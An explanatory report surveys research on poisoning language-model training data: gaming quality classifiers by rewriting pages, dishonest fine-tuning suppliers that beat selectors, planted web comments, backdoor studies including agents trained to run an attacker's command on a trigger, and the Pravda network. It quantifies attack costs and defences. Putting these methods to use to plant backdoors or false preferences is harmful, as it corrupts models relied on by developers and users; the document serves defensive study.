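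They also checked whether the smaller classifier or the language model behind it caused the high scores. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1. This suggests that the language model overrates pages and that the classifier learns to do the same. The 0.77-point gap doesn't apply to ordinary pages, however, because the researchers picked pages whose scores changed most with rewriting, then balanced the sample across all of the language model's ratings. Highly rated pages are rare on the web, so balancing gave them extra weight, and the language model had probably overrated some of them.

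### What a high score measures

A quality classifier can be useful even if its score isn't a measure of quality. Nait Saada and colleagues explain what an ideal classifier of the two-collection kind would calculate for a page x:

score(x) = p_good(x) ÷ (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is how likely such a page is in the good collection, and p_web(x) is how likely it is on the ordinary web. For example, a kind of page that makes up 1% of both scores 0.5. Another kind that makes up 0.09% of the good collection and 0.01% of the web scores 0.9, even though the good collection contains about eleven times as many pages of the first kind. A page therefore scores well by differing from the rest of the web as well as by resembling the good texts. An author can raise a page's score by removing features common on ordinary web pages, such as requests for readers to comment below.

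Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text they had filtered with varying strictness, using several different collections of good text. With most of the collections, stricter filtering improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with two of the collections, very strict filtering left the models worse at predicting the good texts themselves than a model trained on unfiltered data.

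The researchers found the reason by dividing one good collection into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models got better at predicting the top group and much worse at the bottom one. The classifier had in effect filtered the good collection too, favouring the part least like the web. This helped with the science questions because that part was also the most similar to them.

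In another experiment, the researchers took the top 20% of web text from a first round of filtering, which gave them a collection of good texts large enough to train on. A model trained directly on this collection reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the collection to train a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of that classifier's choices reached 53.8%. Filtering can therefore find text that is better for training than the good texts used to train the classifier, not just copies of them.

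The scores did less well on a stricter definition of quality. Nait Saada and colleagues reason that a model trained on a cleaner dataset should do better than one trained on a dirtier dataset, even when both are tested on the dirtier one. This mostly held when they made text dirty by scrambling its words, but not when they sorted text by classifier score. Models trained on text with middling scores were better at predicting the top-scoring 5% of text than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling text was more varied. The models were small and few people define quality this way, but the result is hard to reconcile with treating the score as a scale from worst to best.

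Classifiers learn some patterns by accident. OpenOrca, one of the good collections, contains shorter texts than the web sample, so the classifier learned to give short texts higher scores. Another collection, KnowledgePile, didn't have this effect. DCLM's high scores for non-English sites may be a similar accident. An author who discovers such a pattern can exploit it with almost no effort.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these classifiers are most useful for removing bad pages in bulk, and that developers shouldn't rely on them to pick out a tiny set of excellent ones. Similarly, according to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Gao found in 2021 that very strict filtering could make models worse at many tasks because the classifier's target was a poor stand-in for what the models needed.

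This advice would also reduce the reward for manipulation. Under *Olmo 3*'s curve, a page that moved from the bottom 40% of its topic to the top 5% would be used seven times instead of being dropped. If the developer only removed the worst pages and used the others once, that page would be used once, and a page that was already acceptable would gain nothing from a rewrite.

### Suppliers who test their drafts

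Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote each page once. An adaptive attacker, who knows or can test the defence, would keep adjusting the text. Two papers from 2026 study this kind of attacker, but in fine-tuning data instead of web pages. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. In one form, instruction tuning, each record contains an instruction and a response. Companies often buy or collect these records from outside suppliers, then use a program called a selector to keep the best ones.

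In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) imagine a dishonest supplier who writes several versions of each harmful record, scores them with a copy of the selector, and submits the best. The supplier can't change the selector or see which records it finally picks. The researchers use two measures of success:

survival rate = harmful records selected ÷ harmful records submitted

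enrichment factor = harmful share of the selected records ÷ harmful share of all records

The enrichment factor is the harmful share of the data after selection divided by the share before it, so a value above 1 means selection made the problem worse. In one test, the pool had 1,488 records, 93 of which (6.25%) taught the model to write insecure code. DEITA, a selector designed to find high-quality records, chose 223 records, including all 93 harmful ones (a survival rate of 100%). The harmful share rose to 41.7%, an enrichment factor of 6.67.

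That is as high as it could go. When a selector keeps a fixed fraction b of the records, the formula reduces to

enrichment factor = survival rate ÷ b

A filter that keeps 15% of the records can multiply the harmful records' share of the data by at most 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.67. If it keeps only 5%, the limit rises to 20. Strict selection helps if it removes the harmful records, but if they pass the filter, their share grows because good records are removed.

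Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of harm: insecure code, false facts, and refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the enrichment factors for DEITA and IFD, a selector that favours records that are difficult for a model.

| Selector | Refusing harmless requests | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEITA | 0.93 | 3.6 | 6.67 |
| IFD | 6.07 | 3.6 | 0 |

Neither selector was safe against all three, so a developer can't solve the problem by finding one good selector. Using a larger scoring model didn't help either. With IFD, the concentration of false facts rose from a factor of 2.84 with the smallest model to 7.04 with the largest. The attack also worked when only 0.5% of the pool was harmful, with a factor of 12.81. These last figures come from tests that kept 5% of the records, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

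IFD's factor for refusals was 1.21 when the supplier submitted harmful records without testing drafts, and 6.07 when it submitted the best-scoring drafts. The resulting model refused 94% of harmless test requests, while a model trained on clean data refused none. Across three runs, models trained on DEITA's selection wrote insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 tests, and models trained on clean data never did. Scores on general tests of knowledge and programming hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would probably have missed the damage.

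The selector caused harm by letting in a larger number of harmful records, though the ones it chose were not necessarily worse than the others. Ren and colleagues compared 200 false records that IFD had selected with 200 drawn at random from the same supply. The two sets lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness by exactly the same amount.

The paper describes suppliers who get exact scores, rough grades or no feedback. Its results compare only records chosen using scores with records chosen without them, so they don't show how useful rough grades would be. The paper also doesn't cover a supplier who learns over many rounds which records the buyer accepted, which may be closer to how real suppliers operate.

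### Checking suppliers and adding a second selector

Ren and colleagues propose a two-part defence called CONCERT. One part checks whether the selector has chosen far more of a supplier's records than chance would explain. The check may also flag an honest supplier with unusually good data, so the developer has to review the results. A dishonest supplier can avoid the check by submitting records under several names. When the researchers spread the harmful records over six suppliers, the more sensitive version of the check detected the attack in only 48% of trials with false facts and 34% of those with insecure code.

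The other part ranks every record with two selectors that tend to disagree, and uses only the worse of the two ranks. If one selector ranks a record in the top 2% and the other ranks it at 70%, the record's final rank is 70%. A supplier who tailors a record to one selector gains little unless the other also ranks it highly.

With this rule, the enrichment factor fell from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts and from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code. The models stopped writing insecure code in the tests, and the damage from false facts fell by 75%. The combined ranking kept 96% and 90% of the valuable clean records that the original selector chose. Using only the selector that resisted the attack would have kept 51% and 60%.

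The researchers then let the supplier choose drafts using the combined ranking. No insecure code got through, and the factor for false facts rose only from 0.44 to 0.56. But the supplier chose from drafts the researchers had already generated. They didn't test a supplier who wrote new drafts to rank highly with both selectors, as a determined attacker would do next.

### When strict filtering leaves mostly poison

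In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned data can undo a chatbot's safety training. They mixed 100 harmful records with 1,900 clean ones, removed the lowest-scoring records, and fine-tuned a model on the rest. They compared openly harmful records with records they had rewritten to score well without losing their effect on the model.

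The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Another language model rated Llama 3's answers to 330 dangerous requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and the harm score is the average rating.

| Records removed | Openly harmful records kept | Harm score | Rewritten records kept | Harm score | Harm score, clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.64 | 100% | 3.94 | 2.74 |
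| 10% | 30% | 4.28 | 100% | 3.71 | 2.92 |
| 50% | 6% | 3.20 | 100% | 3.95 | 2.45 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.69 | 91% | 4.01 | 1.73 |

At its strictest setting, the filter removed all of the openly harmful records, and the model was about as safe as one trained on clean data. The rewritten records did less damage before filtering, but almost all of them passed the filter. Their share of the data rose from 5% to about 46%, or 91 of the 200 records that remained.

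Even fine-tuning on clean data (the last column) weakened the model's safety training. The model's harm score was 1.28 before any fine-tuning. Some of the harm in the other columns therefore comes from fine-tuning itself.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other models. The attack was much less reliable when they started from harmless records and tried to make them damaging. Over 80% of these records passed the strictest filtering, but their effect varied by model. The final harm score was 2.36 for Llama 3, compared with 1.73 for clean data, and 2.20 for Llama 2, compared with 1.65. The attack had no visible effect on Qwen2, which scored 1.63, compared with 1.69 for clean data.

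Records written to do well with one selector, DataMan, also did well with two others. An attacker may therefore be able to succeed against a private selector by practising on a public one, at least if the two use similar criteria.

### From fine-tuning data to the web

These results apply only partly to web pages. A supplier hands records directly to the buyer, but a web page must pass crawling, extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication before a classifier scores it. The tests also used pools in which 0.5 to 10% of the records were harmful. If one in a million web pages is planted and the filter keeps a tenth of all pages, the planted share would rise only to one in a hundred thousand, even if every planted page passed.

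For the web, the survival rate is probably a more useful measure than enrichment. In work that Graf and colleagues cite, planting a hidden trigger took 250 documents, so an attacker with that goal needs to know how many planted pages will survive filtering, regardless of their share of the data. Shifting a model's general opinion of a company may require a larger share, in which case enrichment matters more.

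The effect on the finished model could also be weaker than Ren, Li and their colleagues measured, because they tested models immediately after the poisoned fine-tuning. Models train on web text earlier, and Graf and colleagues found that later instruction tuning on clean data removed most of a planted preference.

The basic weakness does carry over, because anyone who learns what raises a fixed score can rewrite text to raise it. DataMan was designed for choosing pretraining data, and web authors can test their text on the public classifiers from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Scores from a developer's private classifier would be harder to get, but Li and colleagues' records also succeeded with other selectors, which suggests that secrecy gives only partial protection.

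CONCERT's check on suppliers would be hard to use on the web, where the nearest equivalent of a supplier is a domain. Ostendorff found that differences between sites account for about half of the variation in page scores, so many honest sites would have far more pages selected than chance would explain. An attacker could also spread planted pages over many domains.

Combining two classifiers looks more practical, and fastText needs little enough computing power to run on billions of pages. But the classifiers would have to differ. The three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested are all built on the same underlying model, and the Wikipedia style raised the average score from each of them. Taking the lowest of those three scores would probably stop fewer rewritten pages than pairing one of them with a classifier trained on different texts. None of the experiments described here tested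 such a pair against rewritten web pages.

Developers could also train a classifier to ignore style by giving a page and its rewritten version the same label. This would make rewriting less effective, but a developer would first have to decide how much style should count, because clear writing is part of what makes a text useful for teaching, and FineWeb-Edu's instructions reward it.

### Poisoning the reference texts

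Someone who altered the examples of good text used to train a classifier could raise the scores of many pages at once without changing the pages. This attack and its likely effect are inferences from how the classifiers work.

A marketer who gets a brand name into 50 of a classifier's examples of good text could lead the classifier to treat the name as a sign of quality. Nait Saada and colleagues' versions of ELI5 and OpenHermes have about 565,000 texts in total. If the name appears on one in a million ordinary pages, it would be about 88 times as common in that collection as on the web. Even so, the effect on most pages would be small. fastText scores a page by averaging its words, so one mention in a 500-word page makes up only 1/500 of the average, and developers usually limit how much a model can learn from rare words.

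A trait shared by most of the collection would have more influence, as text length did in OpenOrca. An attacker would have to supply a large part of the collection to create such a trait. That could happen if a developer bought its good examples from one company or generated them all with one language model. It is much less likely with Wikipedia, because an attacker could change only a few articles before a snapshot.

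Classifiers trained on a language model's ratings have no separate collection of good texts to poison. An attacker could publish pages hoping that some would be included in the rated sample, but wouldn't control the ratings. A page written to get a high rating from the language model might introduce an error into the classifier, but the effect of one page among many would be small.

A developer can protect a collection of good reference texts more easily than a web crawl. ELI5 dates from 2019, so today's Reddit votes can't change a developer's existing copy, and a stored hash would reveal any later alteration to the file. *MiniCPM4*'s developers combined several kinds of good text, including textbooks, instructions and selected web pages, which limits the influence of any one source. They also chose examples on the principle that training on good reference texts should improve a model. That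 test could expose a collection full of useless text, but it would probably miss a few planted documents that had no effect on the model's general performance. To find those, a developer could look for words and names that are unexpectedly common in the collection compared with the ordinary web, and have someone read the texts that contain them.

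## Comments posted on other people's pages

Quality classifiers score whole pages, and many pages include text that the site's owner didn't write. A page with a good article may well pass the filters despite a visitor's comment, and the comment then enters the training set along with the article. In the toy fastText example, 100 poor words on a page of 1,000 lowered its score only from 0.73 to 0.69, and a shorter comment would lower it less.

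Graf and colleagues had a language model write a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia, then added it to a stored copy of a page about education and jobs. The page's quality score was almost 300 times the threshold for its topic.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised the scores of many pages by changing their style. But when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts, the revisions did not significantly improve their survival. This makes sense if the rest of the page mostly determines whether a comment survives. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages carefully than by rewriting comments. Graf and colleagues note that open developers publish enough about their data to make this possible, but they didn't measure how much it would help.

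### From a million pages to 1,340

HalfLife, a method from Graf and colleagues, estimates the chance that a planted text ends up in the final training set (the inclusion probability) by measuring each term of the formula given earlier. They searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for the code that comment systems leave in a page's HTML, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

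They replaced existing comments in the stored pages with planted question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words, rather than posting on real websites, which could have harmed the sites and their users. They then ran the pages through an extraction program and filters used for *Olmo 3*. The last column of the table applies their percentages to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
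|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

Together, the three filters pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is therefore

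0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.

The filters seem to have rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either, because a thousand articles with the same comment are still a thousand different documents. The *Olmo 3* pipeline also removes long passages that recur across documents, but this test didn't include that step. That step might miss comments this short, especially if the attacker varied the wording.

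Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in *Olmo 3*'s data (0.067%). The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished dataset. An attacker would also have to comment on every page that has comments to reach 0.13%.

### How many comments an attacker would have to post

To get a given number of planted comments into the training set, an attacker has to try

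attempts = comments wanted ÷ inclusion probability

For 250 comments, this gives 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post nothing there. The number of comments posted would be much smaller:

250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300

Many sites accept comments only from people with accounts. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without one. An attacker who used only such pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough of them, which is still within the range of 100,000 to a million that the researchers consider practical for automated posting.

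Many sites filter comments for spam or hold them for the owner's approval before publishing them, and a stored copy of a page doesn't show these controls. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have overestimated how many pages are vulnerable. If spam controls stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to post 63,000 comments to get 6,300 published.

The simulation also used pages that the crawler had already collected, so its estimate doesn't account for comments that the crawler would miss. The owner of a page might delete a real comment before the crawler returned, or the crawler might never return. But a comment on a neglected blog can stay up for years.

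All these figures come from one pipeline, which keeps only English pages. Another developer's filters could give different results. Graf and colleagues suspect that languages with less text online are more exposed, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the available data.

### Adverts that never reach the text

Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages to find out why adverts don't reach the extracted text. About 93% of the slots were empty, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the code that fills them when someone opens the page in a browser. They found no text adverts.

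A crawler that works like a browser does load the adverts. When the researchers used one to visit 10,000 of the pages, about three quarters of the ad slots contained separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was all topics suggested by Google and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers run as part of their own pages. These would presumably reach the extracted text, but the attacker would need each publisher's agreement.

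### Where the figure of 250 comes from

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger was a short phrase and the behaviour was to produce gibberish.

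The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document combined some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, they compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

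The larger models were trained on more clean text, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. But Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attacks survived instruction tuning and safety training, which Souly and colleagues did not.

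Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried still had a measurable effect after this training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions, and the third made it favour certain products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

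Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, though further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The pattern also doesn't apply to every kind of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the general decline in a model's ability to predict clean text depends on the share of poisoned tokens.

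The 250 documents were also much longer than comments, averaging 1,680 tokens each, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. Posting 6,300 comments might be enough if only the number of documents matters, but if the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need about 34 times as many, or more than 200,000. Nobody has tested whether a model can learn a backdoor from short comments scattered across ordinary pages, so the estimate of 190,000 pages applies only to getting 250 comments into the data.

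### What planted preferences did

In their experiments on planted preferences, Graf and colleagues added text directly to the training data for three pairs of companies: Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna, and Citroën and Renault. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one company, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. The table shows how much more often their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company than a model trained on clean data did.

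| Planted share of training tokens | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before instruction tuning, the highest share raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.5%. The differences that remained after tuning are small and may be partly noise, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. In the 709-million-parameter model, for example, planting 0.01% left a larger effect than planting 0.1%. When the researchers removed the labels that marked questions and answers, the largest model showed no preference for the favoured company after tuning.

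These experiments used far more planted text than 250 comments would provide. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so planted text making up 0.1% of the data was equivalent to roughly a million comments, and 0.001% to about 10,000. At HalfLife's survival rates, an attacker would have to post around 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the data, and about 26 million to reach the same share of a training set 100 times larger. Backdoors might need only a fixed number of documents, however large the training set is, but no study has shown this for preferences.

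Zhang and colleagues did find that planted preferences survived tuning, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their planted text was more varied, with 40 training questions for each of 100 comparisons, and they used different data for tuning. Either difference could explain the disagreement with Graf and colleagues, but neither study tested this.

### Why triggers may outlast opinions

A trigger phrase seldom appears in clean data, so later training includes few examples that contradict what the model learned about it. Other training data about Boeing and Airbus, however, can weaken a preference for Boeing. Instruction tuning also changes how the model answers ordinary questions, including those about companies. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but none of these experiments compares the two kinds of attack under the same conditions.

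*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive tuning. The researchers studied agents, which are models that can run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch, which taught the models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They then put the models through three stages of clean training.

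The backdoor worked better in larger models, unlike the preferences in Graf and colleagues' study, which faded more as model size increased. With one trigger, the success rate after all the clean training was 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. A test prompt counted as a success if the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. A different trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

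The form of the planted text also mattered. With the first trigger, the success rate was 3.2% for sample conversations and 92.7% for ordinary prose that described the behaviour as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned way of answering more easily than learned knowledge. If so, the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted may have faded partly because the texts were questions and answers. A preference written as ordinary prose might last longer.

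The attack still needed a lot of text, since a 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The weaker trigger then worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run with 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues ran the 2,500-document test only once.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning, adding clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones can strengthen a poisoning attack.

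### Rewriting pages before training

Rephrasing web pages before training, as Nemotron-CC's developers did, can also change planted text. To test this, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text, each in about 260 to 310 pages that had passed the filters. GPT-4o-mini then rephrased every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of pages where it did |
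|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rephrasing is meant to produce normal English with the same meaning, so it removes strange strings but keeps claims. The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, but a backdoor also needs the trigger. Rephrasing would therefore be a good defence against the gibberish backdoor, the one attack shown to work with 250 documents. The developer would have to train only on the rewritten text, since the original pages would still contain the trigger.

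It would do much less about false claims, and might even make them harder to find, because a comment that reads like a stranger's remark could come out in the same style as the article. Hu and colleagues' backdoor might survive too, because it used ordinary prose and, in its most effective form, a trigger that looked like normal text. Neither study tested that combination.

### Separating comments from articles

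A page's HTML often shows where the comments begin, but the extracted text usually doesn't, so later filters can't easily tell a stranger's comment from the article. Graf and colleagues therefore propose comment-aware extraction, in which the extraction program either removes comments or separates them so that the developer can filter them differently.

Some extraction programs already let developers choose whether to include comments. Resiliparse, which Graf and colleagues used, has a setting that treats comment sections as main content. Trafilatura has a setting for including comments, according to its *Core functions* documentation, and its command-line version outputs comments along with the main text. A developer who left comments out would remove most planted ones, provided the program recognised the comment section. It would probably have more trouble with custom comment forms than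 with standard systems such as WordPress.

A developer who removed everything written by users would also lose useful text. Readers correct mistakes in articles, and someone who has tried a programming tutorial may explain why its instructions no longer work. On a forum, the comments are the main content. The ELI5 answers that DCLM and *Olmo 3* use as examples of good text are Reddit comments, so the developer would be discarding some of the material that developers value most. A developer could keep forum threads and remove only the comments under articles, but an attacker can post in forums too.

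Scoring each comment separately would keep more of the good ones. In the toy fastText example, the poor words would score 0.27 by themselves and fail a threshold of 0.5. But a 40-word text gives a classifier little evidence, and an attacker could rewrite the comment to pass, as the dishonest suppliers did with their records.

Graf and colleagues also suggest filtering comments by age. For example, a developer could leave out anything posted in the past month, to give moderators time to delete spam. Like the proposed delay for Wikipedia snapshots, this works only if someone moderates the page. The researchers didn't test any of these filters or measure how much good discussion each would remove.

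### Moderation by site owners

Website owners can stop planted comments before a crawler sees them by requiring accounts, limiting how often a visitor may post, or using software that flags repetitive comments. In Graf and colleagues' sample, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so better default settings in WordPress could protect a large part of the web without owners having to do anything.

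These measures make an attacker's work harder in different ways. If half of the open sites began to require accounts, an attacker who avoided accounts would have to search twice as many pages but could post the same number of comments. If moderators deleted half of the planted comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post twice as many, and spam filters can detect a larger campaign more easily.

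Requiring accounts also discourages honest commenters, especially those who want to ask about an illness or describe a bad employer anonymously. Approving every comment by hand takes time that the owner of a small site may not have. Most owners have their own reasons to remove spam, but they may not recognize a single polite comment recommending one company over another as spam, and many old blogs are no longer maintained. AI developers can't rely on moderation in these cases, so they would have to filter the comments themselves.

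## The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect on chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. It is a real operation, whereas the figures for planted comments come from simulations. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether the network changes what chatbots tell people. "Pravda" means "truth", and the network has no connection with the older Russian media outlets of the same name.

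### A web company in Crimea

Many of the basic facts about the network come from *PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024), an investigation by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. VIGINUM counted 193 sites in three groups. The oldest group, 147 sites created from 2013 onwards, mostly carries local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites appeared in 2022, after Russia's invasion, and target Russian speakers in Ukraine. The last five opened in June 2023 for readers in Western countries, including France, Germany and Britain.

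None of the sites produces original content. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where necessary. The translation can go wrong, as when the French site called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column".

The second part of VIGINUM's *PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024) traces the sites to TigerWeb, a small web development company in Crimea, and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst and confirmed the link. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) explains that TigerWeb's website shared an advertising code with several of the news sites. VIGINUM also found technical similarities to Inforos, a set of websites that the US government attributes to Russian military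 intelligence. VIGINUM suggests that TigerWeb may be a contractor but couldn't identify the client.

By early 2025, the network had moved most of its newer sites to a single domain, news-pravda.com, and was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives NewsGuard's figure of 150 sites, while the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains. The exact number matters little because new subdomains are free to create. NewsGuard estimates that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 9,800 a day.

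Few people seem to read the sites. The five Western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, according to VIGINUM. Together they had published 152,464 articles in less than three months that summer, so if they kept up that pace, they got about three visits per new article. The French site's Telegram channel had 119 subscribers.

### Evidence that the network is meant for machines

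In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* concluded that the network "appears" to exist to flood large language models (LLMs) with pro-Kremlin content. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the reasons for this conclusion are that the sites publish an enormous amount, are awkward for people to use, and attract very little human engagement. The project called the tactic "LLM grooming", a term NewsGuard uses broadly to mean publishing material in the hope that it will enter training data or the search results that chatbots read.

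DFRLab was more confident a year later, writing in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape the answers of certain models. It noted that the English site makes crawling easy by providing a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, and a sitemap, which lists the addresses of its pages.

These files are weak evidence of intent, since ordinary websites use them to attract search engines, and TigerWeb sells search optimisation. The automation is also older than the chatbots. Shevchenko registered 25 sites on one day in December 2013, each within three minutes of the last. In its own 2025 investigation, DFRLab said the network had a different purpose, to reach more people and get around sanctions. A contractor paid per article would also produce many pages that nobody reads.

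John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, came closest to stating the aim openly when he told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but VIGINUM and DFRLab trace the Pravda sites to TigerWeb, not to Dougan.

The funding is easier to trace in another case. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, a column from October 2026, describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. According to a researcher it cites, the Israeli government paid an advertising firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, and the firm created the site. Investigators have documented how Pravda copies and translates material and helps crawlers, but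 they have inferred its purpose.

### Volume, copies, links and Wikipedia

The Pravda network has got into Common Crawl by publishing in volume. DFRLab found only 37 English-language Pravda pages in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably begun to treat the domain as more valuable. Part of the increase may have occurred simply because the network only started sending visitors to news-pravda.com in autumn 2024.

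Even 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive that adds about 2 billion pages in each release. If they passed filtering at the average rate in the *Olmo 3* pipeline, about one in eighty, about 500 would remain. DFRLab mentions the finding about 250 poisoned documents, but that finding concerned a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. Nobody has shown that 500 ordinary articles could change what a model says about Ukraine.

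Repeating an article across several languages probably helps more than repeating it in one, because deduplication doesn't remove translations. The move to subdomains may have weakened one signal, because Common Crawl's domain graph would merge all 140 into a single site, and links between them would add nothing to its score. A developer could also block them all with one blocklist entry.

The investigations contain little information about links to the network from other sites. VIGINUM found that 304 automated accounts on X shared six of the network's articles, but in a web graph those posts would all be links from the same site. Neither VIGINUM nor DFRLab reports a PageRank or centrality score for the network.

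VIGINUM also describes an edit to French Wikipedia in December 2023, when a user added two Pravda pages as sources to a day-old article about a naval operation in the Red Sea. Both pages had copied their text from pro-Russian Telegram channels, and citing them on Wikipedia made the Telegram posts look like news reports. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites a later DFRLab investigation of citations to the network on Wikipedia, in chatbots and on X.

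VIGINUM found the network's clearest success in search ranking, though only for narrow searches. The network's French site didn't appear among the first results for "France Ukraine" or "Russia War", but it was the top Google result when investigators searched for "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore retrieve the network's pages when a user asks about something obscure.

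### One answer in three or one in twenty

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, on false claims the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of answers repeated a false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

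Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Some press coverage turned this into a claim about training, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But a wrong answer alone can't show whether the chatbot learned the claim in training or found it in a search.

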